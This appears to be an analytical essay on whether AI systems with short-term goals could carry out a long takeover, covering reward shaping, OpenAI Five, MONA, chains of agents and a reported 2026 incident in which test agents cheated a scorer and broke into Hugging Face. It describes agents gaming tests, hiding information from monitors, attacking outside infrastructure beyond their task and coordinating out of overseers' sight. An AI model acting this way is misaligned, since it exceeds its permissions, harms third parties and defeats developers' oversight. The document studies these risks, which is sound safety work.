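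The disagreement then depends on how capable and reliable the short-term AI systems on the human side are, which can't be inferred from the unpredictability of the distant future. People may keep their advantage if these systems do what people ask and are as good at hacking and defense as the AI attempting a takeover. If they are weaker, or share that AI's goals, human control of long-range strategy won't help much.

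### What forecasting contests show

Forecasting contests partly test whether AI can match human foresight. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring of 2026, but it was 20 points in the spring of 2025.

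These results show that AI systems can predict public events over a few months about as well as the best people can. In AI 2027's race ending, people lose control in about four months, so an AI on that schedule might not need to predict events any further ahead.

The results fit both sides of the argument about unpredictability. If human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, bots should catch up with them and then stop improving, as Barak and Edelman would expect. If people are well below the limit, bots should pull ahead. Two ties in a row are slight evidence that people are near the limit, while the Metaculus Cup result is slight evidence that they are not. The underlying question, as *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* describes it, is whether humanity has already found all the predictable structure in the world. Another year or two of contests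 should help answer it for short-range questions.

Forecasting contests can't show how well today's AI systems predict events five years ahead, because the systems will be obsolete by the time their forecasts can be scored. Forecasting also differs from plotting a takeover. A contest forecast rarely changes the event it predicts, but an AI attempting a takeover would change the world it was trying to predict, and its opponents would react.

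### How far ahead a replanner still has to look

An AI that replans still needs a direction, but this can be as simple as gaining access, computing power and people's trust, which would be useful in almost any takeover. The AI must also care about what it will eventually do with them. Replanning therefore shortens the planning horizon it needs but not the goal horizon. The AI could plan only a week at a time while pursuing a goal three years away.

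An AI system also needs to know whether it is getting closer to its goal. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner using a learned model of its surroundings reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. The fault was in how it measured distance to the goal. When it instead used an estimate of how long each goal would take to reach, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. But with another version of the model, whose predictions drifted further from reality, the planner succeeded only 34% of the time using this kind of measure, compared with 70% using a simpler one based on position.

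An AI attempting a takeover could easily count its money and computers, but people's suspicion of it would be much harder to measure. Judged by money and computers alone, the AI could appear to be doing better every week until its developer shut it down.

An AI would probably need to look furthest ahead to avoid irreversible mistakes. If it couldn't plan that far, it could take only steps that it could abandon without anyone noticing. Much preparation might qualify, including learning how a company's security works and earning its managers' trust. Copying itself to outside computers would not, because the copy could be found later. Before a step like that, the AI would have to look far enough ahead to judge whether it would be caught.

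How far ahead the AI must plan depends on the longest delay between a decision it can't undo and the consequences of that decision. This delay may be much shorter than the takeover. In AI 2027, Agent-4's loyal successor is running about two months after Agent-4 starts planning it. Agent-4 may be unable to fix a mistake in the design later, so it has to look at least that far ahead. But it can leave the planning for most of the next two and a half years to its successor. A sudden open attack might leave no time for replanning and so require a detailed plan, as a coup does, but that plan might need to cover only a day.

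## Can training on short-term rewards produce long-term strategy?

A planner that looks one step ahead can match one with an infinite horizon if it has the right estimate, V, of the value of everything that follows. Engineers can calculate V for simple linear systems, but nobody can calculate it for a video game or a political struggle, so an AI system would have to learn it. If training can summarize the distant consequences of each situation in a single number, an agent could carry out a long strategy by comparing only its next few options.

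### How a number can replace foresight

The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates each state's value to the values of the states one step away. If the agent knows where each action leads, it is

V(s) = max [r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state it leads to, and the agent picks the action that makes the sum largest.

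Suppose an agent starts in state A. It can take one point and end the game, or move to B for no points. From B it can move to C, again for no points, and at C it collects ten points and the game ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, C is worth 10 and B is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. At A, moving to B is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than the one point available now, so the agent moves. It looks only one step ahead, but B's value already includes the discounted ten points from C.

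The agent can learn these values without considering the whole route. At first all its estimates are zero, so it usually takes the one point. Eventually it tries something else, reaches C and learns that C is worth 10. This information then travels backward one step at a time. The next time the agent moves from B to C, it raises its estimate for B to 9, and the next time it moves from A to B, it raises its estimate for A to 8.1.

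The agent will still stop at A if the discount factor γ is below about 0.32, because the ten points are then worth less than the one point at A. To learn not to stop, it must also have reached C at least once, since until then none of its estimates reflect the ten points.

### Bonuses along the way

In a long game, an agent acting at random may almost never reach the final reward, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. Suppose the agent can also walk back from B to A, and the designer gives two points for every arrival at B. Walking back and forth forever is then worth about 10.5 points, while going on to C is worth 10.1, so the best policy never goes on to C.

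Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. If B has a potential of 2 and A has a potential of zero, arriving at B pays 1.8 points and leaving it for A costs 2. After discounting, the round trip earns exactly nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best, and that any other bonus might, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

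The ideal potential is the value function. With this potential, every step toward C in the example earns a total of zero, while taking the one point at A earns 1 − 8.1 = −7.1. Even an agent with γ = 0, which maximizes only its next reward, would walk to C. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving such bonuses has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates. A person who designs good bonuses therefore gives the agent some of their own foresight.

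### OpenAI Five

The best-known test of these ideas in a long contest is OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2. Each team of five characters defends a base and wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A copy of the same neural network controlled each character on OpenAI Five's team, choosing actions from what it observed without searching through possible futures. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

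A 45-minute game of Dota 2 takes about 20,000 steps. In a post about an early version of its Dota 2 system, OpenAI (2018) reported raising the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to five minutes. That version had beaten only amateur and semi-professional teams. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the version that beat the champions ended up with an effective horizon of 840 seconds, which implies a half-life of nearly ten minutes.

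| Stage of training | Discount factor | Half-life | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, start | 0.998 | 46 seconds | Practically zero |
| Early version, June 2018 | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 0.2% |
| Champion version, April 2019 | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 4% |

OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued its training with longer horizons. As the horizon grew, the agent won more often against the version it started from. This continued through the longest horizons tested, between six and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

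Training used much shorter stretches of play than these horizons suggest. The system learned from slices of about 34 seconds and used a value estimate at the end of each slice to account for the rest of the game. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, add that each update traced the network's calculations back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds.

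OpenAI Five still played with apparent foresight. It repeatedly gave up the part of the map it could defend most easily to take control of the enemy's, which forced the fighting onto ground that favored it. A professional commentator said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play. Early in training, the champion version favored big fights over saving resources and couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later it learned to avoid fights when it was losing and build up its strength first.

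To look for plans inside the network, Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict future events from its memory. These networks could often predict, 30 to 90 seconds in advance, which enemy buildings a hero would attack. In one game against the champions, they predicted an attack on a tower, but the prediction changed when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. This is good evidence that the original network's memory contained information about its future actions, but weaker evidence that it had a plan, since a habit can be just as predictable. The researchers found nothing that reached ten minutes ahead. A strategy that pays off after ten minutes might consist of aims about a minute away, each chosen because it leads to a state with high value.

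### How much of the strategy came from people?

OpenAI's staff wrote the bonuses at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota. Winning earned five points, destroying an enemy tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5, and destroying a barracks earned six, while a hero's death subtracted one. Gold, experience and health earned small rewards. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, so that the many rewards late in a game wouldn't outweigh the early ones. People also scripted which items the heroes bought and the order in which they improved their abilities.

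An agent that destroys towers because it earns points for them has not discovered for itself that destroying towers helps win the game. The bonuses only loosely followed Ng and colleagues' formula, so they could have changed which policy was best. OpenAI tested how much the bonuses affected the results by training agents whose reward depended only on whether they won or lost.

In a simpler version of the game with one hero on each side, the agent took about ten times longer to train and reached the level of semi-professional players, below OpenAI's best agent. In the full game, OpenAI ran a small experiment with the effective horizon lengthened to an hour. The agent reached 155 on OpenAI's skill scale, where a gap of 8.3 points means the better side wins 80% of the time. A program with hand-written rules scored about 100, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. The agent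 played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate its heroes in later fights.

Training can produce some strategy from a single reward at the end of a game thousands of steps long. The hints made learning much faster, and perhaps made the resulting strategy much better, but the small experiment can't show how well the agent would have played without them if it had been given the full training budget. The agent may have learned to give up one side of the map to win the other because of the rewards people had set for towers, although nobody rewarded that trade directly.

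### Look-ahead inside chess networks

A neural network might do something like search internally even if it doesn't run a search program. Strong chess engines usually combine search with a neural network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by a Google DeepMind team, explains that engines such as Leela Chess Zero search through possible moves and use a neural network to judge the positions they reach. But Leela also has a policy network that can choose a move from the current position alone.

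Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Changing its internal activity on the squares where future moves would land had unusually large effects on the move it chose. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple program could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity, with 92% accuracy. The first result matters more because it suggests that the network uses information about future moves rather than merely containing it.

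*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network looks up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that it considers several lines of play. How far it looked depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so it may work out a good line and play something else.

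A system that outputs one move at a time can therefore still look several moves ahead, so it is risky to infer a short planning horizon from the form of an AI system's output. But a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves, so even a system that looks seven moves ahead has to rely on learned judgment of which positions are good for most of the game.

### Shortsighted agents that act for later

If a value estimate makes an agent farsighted, setting the discount factor γ to zero should make it shortsighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

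| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |
| Defected | −½ | −1 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current turn, but it lowers the next turn's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero per turn, and one that always defects averages −½. A shortsighted agent should defect every time, and agents trained by a standard method with γ = 0 almost always did.

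Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, many of the agents learned to cooperate, although each still had a discount factor of zero. The outer loop measured performance after several turns, when cooperators were benefiting from their earlier choices, so it selected for cooperation even though the inner training gave agents no incentive to cooperate.

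Krueger and colleagues also saw cooperation without an outer loop when they used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly saw the results of cooperating after cooperating and defecting after defecting, which made cooperation look better than it was.

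One remedy was to rotate the agents through separate copies of the game, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next agent. This brought cooperation close to its normal level, though it reached 20% in some runs with small populations. The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender, where showing users a topic made them more interested in it. The outer loop produced more accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate.

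These environments are very simple, and in the dilemma the later gain is only one turn away. They show that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee shortsighted behavior, but not that such training could produce a plan lasting months. The same kind of selection could happen outside the laboratory if a company tries five versions of a model and keeps the one that brings in the most money after three months. That choice favors behavior that earns more over three months, even if each version learned only from single conversations. But choosing among five versions is a much weaker pressure than training, and in Krueger and colleagues' tests the effect appeared less often in small populations.

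### Approval in place of outcomes

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to keep the benefits of foresight while controlling where it comes from. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action with the highest r + γV(s′), where V reflects what happened later in training. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's advance judgment of how useful the action will be, so the agent never learns from what its action leads to.

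*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in an unwanted way by combining steps that would not be enough on their own. The paper compares the method with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. Only ordinary training let later rewards influence earlier actions.

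In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that bad code could pass. Its measured score rose, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Models trained with MONA had lower measured scores but wrote better code. The setting is less realistic because Farquhar and colleagues told the model to start out as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

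In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances as a cause for concern. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as an honest model could.

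The monitor may not have caused the hiding, though. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but the model still hid it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

In the third environment, an agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole. It earned one point for doing so and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both, while agents that optimized one step at a time did not.

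Ordinary training doesn't always produce such tricks. In a fourth environment, which Farquhar and colleagues left out of the main results, two models bid against each other in repeated auctions and could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices. They tried secret signals but never settled into cooperating, possibly because of problems with the training setup.

MONA is designed for human oversight, but in these experiments the approval came from AI models and computed values. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. The results are good evidence that cutting the link between later rewards and earlier actions removes a particular kind of trick, but they provide little evidence about plans with hundreds of steps.

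How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval exactly matched the true value of what follows, MONA would find the best possible policy, for the same reason that perfect bonuses lead even a shortsighted agent to C. With ordinary approval, the agent learns only plans that the overseer recognizes as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this loss in performance, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

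MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from tricking its overseer in a single step, and the multi-step tricks return if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy. MONA doesn't remove a long-term goal that a model acquired another way, either.

### A contest that nobody can rehearse

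OpenAI (2019) estimates that OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself in ten months, equivalent to more than 500 million 45-minute games. The system could trace the value of a move back from the end of each game. OpenAI notes that gathering so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation. No AI has ever completed a takeover, so no training process has been able to trace value back from one. In the three-state example, this is like trying to learn the value of A when nobody has ever reached C.

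An AI trained on short-term rewards could learn some long-term strategy from what people have written. Histories of coups and conquests describe what helped and what didn't, and Pizarro could copy Cortés without having conquered Mexico. People also save for retirement without having retired, because they understand roughly how money and aging work. An AI with a good general understanding of the world could likewise judge that a position is useful without having seen it pay off. But that judgment would come from a model of the world rather than a value estimate tested against results, and its errors would be hardest to notice in situations unlike any in the written record.

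Training on ordinary commercial tasks could also teach an agent to value money, computer access and people's trust, because these help with many such tasks. They would then work like OpenAI's bonuses for towers, except that nobody would have chosen them with a takeover in mind. The agent might gather them without being good at judging when to use them against people.

Even with all its practice, OpenAI Five lost 42 public games to 29 teams, some of which beat it more than once. An AI attempting a takeover would face human defenses without ever having practiced a full takeover attempt.

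A model can still practice some smaller parts of a takeover during training. It might try thousands of times to get around a rule and be penalized only when a monitor notices. Each attempt then teaches it something about what monitors miss, even if every episode lasts a few minutes. Concealment may therefore be easier to learn from short-term rewards than the final move against people, which no episode includes.

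## Can many short-term goals replace one long-term goal?

No training episode includes a whole takeover, but many agents could each carry out part of one. Today's agent might find a password because it helps with today's task, and tomorrow's agent might use that password for a different task, even if neither has a goal that extends to next year. For such actions to add up to lasting control, they would have to serve the same end for weeks or months. Short-term goals can combine in at least three ways, which differ in what keeps the actions directed at that end.

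### Three kinds of chain

In a *coordinated* chain, one member has a long-term goal, divides a plan into short tasks and hands them out. For example, an electrician working on a family's new house only has to care about being paid that week, even though the family cares about the next thirty years.

In a *relay*, nobody has a plan, but each agent happens to leave things in a state the next one can use. Footpaths across fields form this way. Each walker only wants to reach the other side, but flattens a little grass and makes the route easier for the next walker.

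In a *pool*, many agents want the same thing at the same time and combine their efforts. A bank run is an accidental pool. Each depositor wants their own money today, and together they ruin the bank, though none of them wanted to.

| Kind of chain | Where the long-range direction comes from | Who must care about the distant future |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | The coordinator's goal | The coordinator |
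| Relay | Short-term aims that stay similar from one agent to the next | Nobody |
| Pool | An interest that many agents share for a while | Nobody |

A coordinated chain still needs a long-term goal, but only one agent has to have it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how this could happen among AIs that mostly want to score well on their current tasks. An occasional copy might develop a larger ambition, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious job, and promise the others a reward for helping. They could believe the promise if a takeover looked feasible, because the winner would give up almost nothing by rewarding them.

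Only one agent has to develop the ambition, though it would still have to win over the others. If one agent in 10,000 developed it (an invented rate), a group of 1,200 would have an 11% chance of including at least one such agent, and a group of 20,000 would have an 86% chance.

Relays and pools don't need such an agent, but they produce only outcomes that short-term interests already lead to. A relay could therefore accumulate passwords, money and computing power, which help with many tasks, more easily than it could take a step that helps only with a takeover. A pool can do lasting damage quickly without giving any member control, just as a bank run can ruin a bank without putting any depositor in charge of it.

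### A plan whose first stage pays nothing

Suppose three agents work on consecutive days, and each cares only about its own day. Each stage of a plan depends on the one before.

| Stage | Cost to that day's agent | Gain to that day's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 100 |

A single agent that cared about all three days would give up 3 points to gain 103. If each day instead had its own agent that cared only about that day, the Tuesday and Wednesday agents would be willing to do their parts, but the Monday agent would lose a point by doing its part, so it would not start the plan.

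An agent could still take the first step on Monday for several reasons. A coordinator who cares about Wednesday could give Monday's agent two points on Monday for taking it. Monday's agent might also care slightly about its successors. They would gain a net 101 points between them, so Monday's agent will help if it values their points at more than about 1% of its own. Or an agent might take the first step for an unrelated reason. If one agent in a hundred would do that, and 300 are working on Monday, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them does.

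Developers might provide the missing incentive on purpose. Redwood Research suggests linking short-term forecasts of a long-term result, so that an agent earns its reward soon after acting. Monday's agent would then be rewarded on Monday for raising the forecast for Wednesday, and the developers would coordinate the agents by choosing the result. Redwood Research also warns that gaming a long-term measure could do more harm than gaming a short-term one.

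A chain of agents with short-term goals can break after it has started, because a later agent may have a different goal for which the earlier work is useless. If each handover has a 90% chance of success, a chain of 20 handovers has only a 12% chance. If three agents find each piece of unfinished work instead, and each independently has a 90% chance of continuing it, the chance that all 20 handovers succeed rises to 98%.

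The reward can also come too late for any of the agents to value it. If the 100 points arrive on Friday, Wednesday's agent has no reason to act, because it places no value on anything that happens on Friday. Adding a thousand more agents like it wouldn't change that. As with the coffee-fetching AI, neither would a larger reward.

However, an agent's deadline may be later than it looks. An agent that wants a high score for today's work may be willing to receive it next month. Someone who gained power on Friday could then give Monday's work a high score, and an agent that expected this would have a reason to help them gain power.

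### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in separate tests formed a group and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the group's messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

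OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and many of the agents that got one started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but these agents noticed traces of one another in a shared service that supplied them with software.

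Late on July 8, a stuck agent used that service to ask the others for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on what became a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

Within four hours, the AI agents had a cheat that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt (2026). But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to fool this check. OpenAI didn't use one, so they could have had perfect scores just by submitting their answers.

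About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder and far more of its working budget left. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the main organizer. It gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. Wijk and colleagues checked a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the organizer. The group also developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing other agents' plans, and later a way to prove who had written a message.

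Progress often depended on agents that put their own tasks at risk. Some ran experiments that could crash their own runs, and several did. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running, when it could no longer help them.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On July 10, an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet, and on July 11 agents got into the platform's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped other work to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period took part, and the total number of participants reached about 700. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

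Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to these labels, which the researchers did not have time to check carefully, the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked.

| Reason for joining (agents could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
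| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their assignment. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. A few thought about telling a human, but none tried.

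Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the leaders of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### What held the agents together?

The incident was partly a pool, because hundreds of agents wanted to beat the same scorer. It was also partly a relay, because agents whose runs were ending passed on notes and tools. It had coordinators too, but the main one, like the other agents, apparently wanted to pass its own test. A group can therefore have a coordinator without any member having a long-term goal.

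Agents with narrow tasks can evidently keep a joint project going after individual members drop out. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that some projects lasted several agent "lifetimes". But some agents had budgets for several days of work, and the main organizer, which arrived on July 9, was still giving out assignments during the attack on July 11, so this isn't a case of agents with one-hour lives building a five-day project.

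The early sacrifices are harder to explain. The founder gave up almost nothing by sending its first message, and it had its own reason to ask for help. Many of the later volunteers had little to lose because they were nearly out of budget or thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer after submission eventually backed out of doing it, because it thought the risk to its own task was too high. Another agent had a very large budget left but gave in to pressure after deciding that its chances were probably close to zero. When an agent has so little to lose, even slight concern for others is enough, as it is for Monday's agent.

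Training may be the source of that concern. About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model. OpenAI reports that agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May, and that it trained this model in the same period. OpenAI replaced the software service before the July tests, which erased the old messages, but the agents soon found another way to leave notes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If training gave all these agents the same habits, those habits could keep them working in the same direction across separate runs. This is only a plausible guess, because the outside investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose.

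Nothing in the incident suggests that the agents shared an aim of lasting control. Their effort closely followed their interest in the test. The main organizer hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to those running ExploitGym, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. When their stolen credentials stopped working, some agents waited or reported the loss to the board. An agent had no further use for the scorer once its evaluation was over, so the agents' shared interest in it lasted only as long as their evaluations.

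The board itself lasted longer, and a later wave of agents found it after July 13 and adopted some of its conventions. The break-in at OpenAI's own systems also continued past that date. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate these events. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had joined the attack, to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought infrastructure or credentials in general, which would be just as useful to a successor with a more ambitious goal.

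Cotra feels that, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to a full takeover, but says the agents weren't really pursuing a long-term goal. Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Those agents would need a reason to continue after the test, which the July agents lacked.

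### How developers could lengthen goals by accident

Christiano argues that developers might give AIs such a reason without meaning to. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and scores it on what happens in the first hour after release, including crashes, running costs and complaints. Testing code in use reveals more than reading it, so companies that score this way may get better software. But the AI can also earn a high score by hiding the crashes or deleting the complaints.

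Weeks later, the company discovers some faked records, labels them as bad behavior, and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would discover within weeks. In the second case, its horizon has grown from an hour to a few weeks. If the company later finds better-hidden tampering and trains on that too, the horizon may grow to months or years. The process could end with tampering that people can no longer correct, because the AI systems have taken control.

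Selection can have the same effect even if no individual AI changes its goals. In Christiano's example, 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever it benefits them immediately, while the long-term systems wait. Suppose each round of checks catches 90% of the short-term systems and none of the long-term ones, and developers discard every system they catch. The share with long-term goals rises from 5% to 34% after one round and 84% after two.

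Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques. Redwood Research describes the same escalating problem, and expects desperate developers to train against dangerous behavior even when they aren't sure whether this makes the AI safer or just more careful.

Edelman objected that Christiano's scenario requires companies to ignore the danger he describes. It is hard to hide tampering almost perfectly, and a dishonest AI harms a company much as a dishonest accountant would, so the company has good reason to find the cause. Another participant in the discussion replied that companies often prefer to make the visible problem go away, and compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

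The events of July give some support to both sides. The agents left a huge amount of evidence, as Edelman would expect. But on June 27 a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, and OpenAI reports that its on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

### Keeping short-term systems short-term

Barak and Edelman think developers can avoid these problems by building AIs that have only short-term goals, and that such AIs will provide most of the technology's benefits. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future code. It could write a faulty test today, accept a low score, and earn easy points on later tasks. They expect it not to, because it is trained to maximize its score on each task separately, like Monday's agent, which won't accept a loss for Wednesday's gain. They concede in a footnote that training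 on short episodes could accidentally produce a long-term goal, but they expect preventing this to be easier than aligning an AI that is meant to care about the long term.

Barak later described how a company might work this way. Different AIs would propose a new feature, write the code, test it, release it and evaluate the results. Each would have its own measure of success, such as the number of bugs a tester finds, and people could understand the measures even if they couldn't understand the code. The company also wouldn't have to keep training the AIs on what happened after release, and without that feedback Christiano's ratchet wouldn't start.

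Barak and Edelman add that training on distant outcomes is inefficient, because few attempts at a long task get far enough to teach the AI what works. This is a serious obstacle to training an AI directly on year-long projects, but less of one to the ratchet, which requires only some examples of tampering that people discovered late.

Christiano agreed that dividing work among AIs that check one another is promising, but questioned how well people could supervise them. He compared these supervisors to managers who know little about software but must judge expert engineers who care only about looking good today. Human companies cope with this partly by building trust over years. He could accept a 75% chance that AI built in the current way would avoid the problem, but thought 99% would be hard to defend.

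The July agents closely resembled the systems Barak and Edelman have in mind, since each had one well-defined software task. These narrow tasks didn't prevent a harmful joint project, because the agents could communicate. Short-term goals are therefore a much better safeguard when developers also stop the agents from communicating.

They may also make agents better at monitoring one another, since a reward-seeking AI would report other copies if it were rewarded for doing so. None of the July agents reported the others, but nobody had offered them a reward for it, and some saw no way to reach a human. Redwood Research also suggests giving agents smaller assignments, such as improving one part of a training process on a limited budget, so that subverting the whole company would be a poor way to score well. The drawback is that agents would work together less well on the larger goal.

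Companies may not want to give up the advantage of training AIs on long-term results. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that almost everyone might switch to AIs trained this way even if the advantage were only as large as that from 50% more computing power. Barak replied that such training could remain uneconomical for a long time, because useful data becomes scarcer and learning harder as the horizon grows. Since that exchange, the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete has grown from minutes to about a working week, which gives companies a stronger reason to try training on long-term results.

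## How much time can speed and parallel copies save?

An AI whose goals reach only a few months ahead could still pursue a plan that would take people years, if it could finish within those months. It might do this by thinking faster, which shortens every mental step, including steps that have to happen in order. It might also run more copies of itself, but these shorten only the work they can divide among themselves. Neither method shortens the wait for a factory, a ship, a cell culture or a monthly committee meeting.

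### From 30 months to three and a half

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a computer program gains from extra processors. If part of the program has to run in sequence, that part sets a minimum running time, however many processors share the rest. Adding a speed-up and a fixed share of waiting gives

new time = old time × (w + s/k + d/(kn))

Here w, s and d are the shares of the original time spent on waiting, sequential thought and divisible work, and they add up to 1. There are n copies, and each thinks k times faster than before.

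Suppose a plan would take one agent 30 months at human speed, with w = 0.1, s = 0.3 and d = 0.6.

| Speed | Copies | Waiting | Sequential thought | Divisible work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Human | 1,000 | 3 months | 9 months | 13 hours | 12 months |
| 20 times human | 1 | 3 months | 14 days | 27 days | 4.4 months |
| 20 times human | 1,000 | 3 months | 14 days | 40 minutes | 3.5 months |

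With both advantages the plan takes about 3.5 months, and three of those are waiting. Infinite speed would save only another two weeks.

Speed helps more than copies in this example. Eight fast copies would finish the divisible work in about three and a half days, so adding the other 992 would save less than that. Copies matter much more when there is more work to divide. A thousand years of divisible work would take one agent 50 years at 20 times human speed, but a thousand such agents could finish it in 18 days.

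The shares are invented, and the total depends mostly on w, the share of the original plan spent waiting. If waiting takes up 1% of the plan and the other two shares keep their proportions, the total falls to 24 days. If waiting takes up 30%, the total is more than nine months.

### How fast do models work?

A token is a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. At 100 tokens per second, a fairly ordinary speed for commercial models in 2025, a model writes about 4,500 words per minute. Adults read about 240 words per minute and type about 40, so the model writes about 19 times faster than a person reads and over 100 times faster than a person types.

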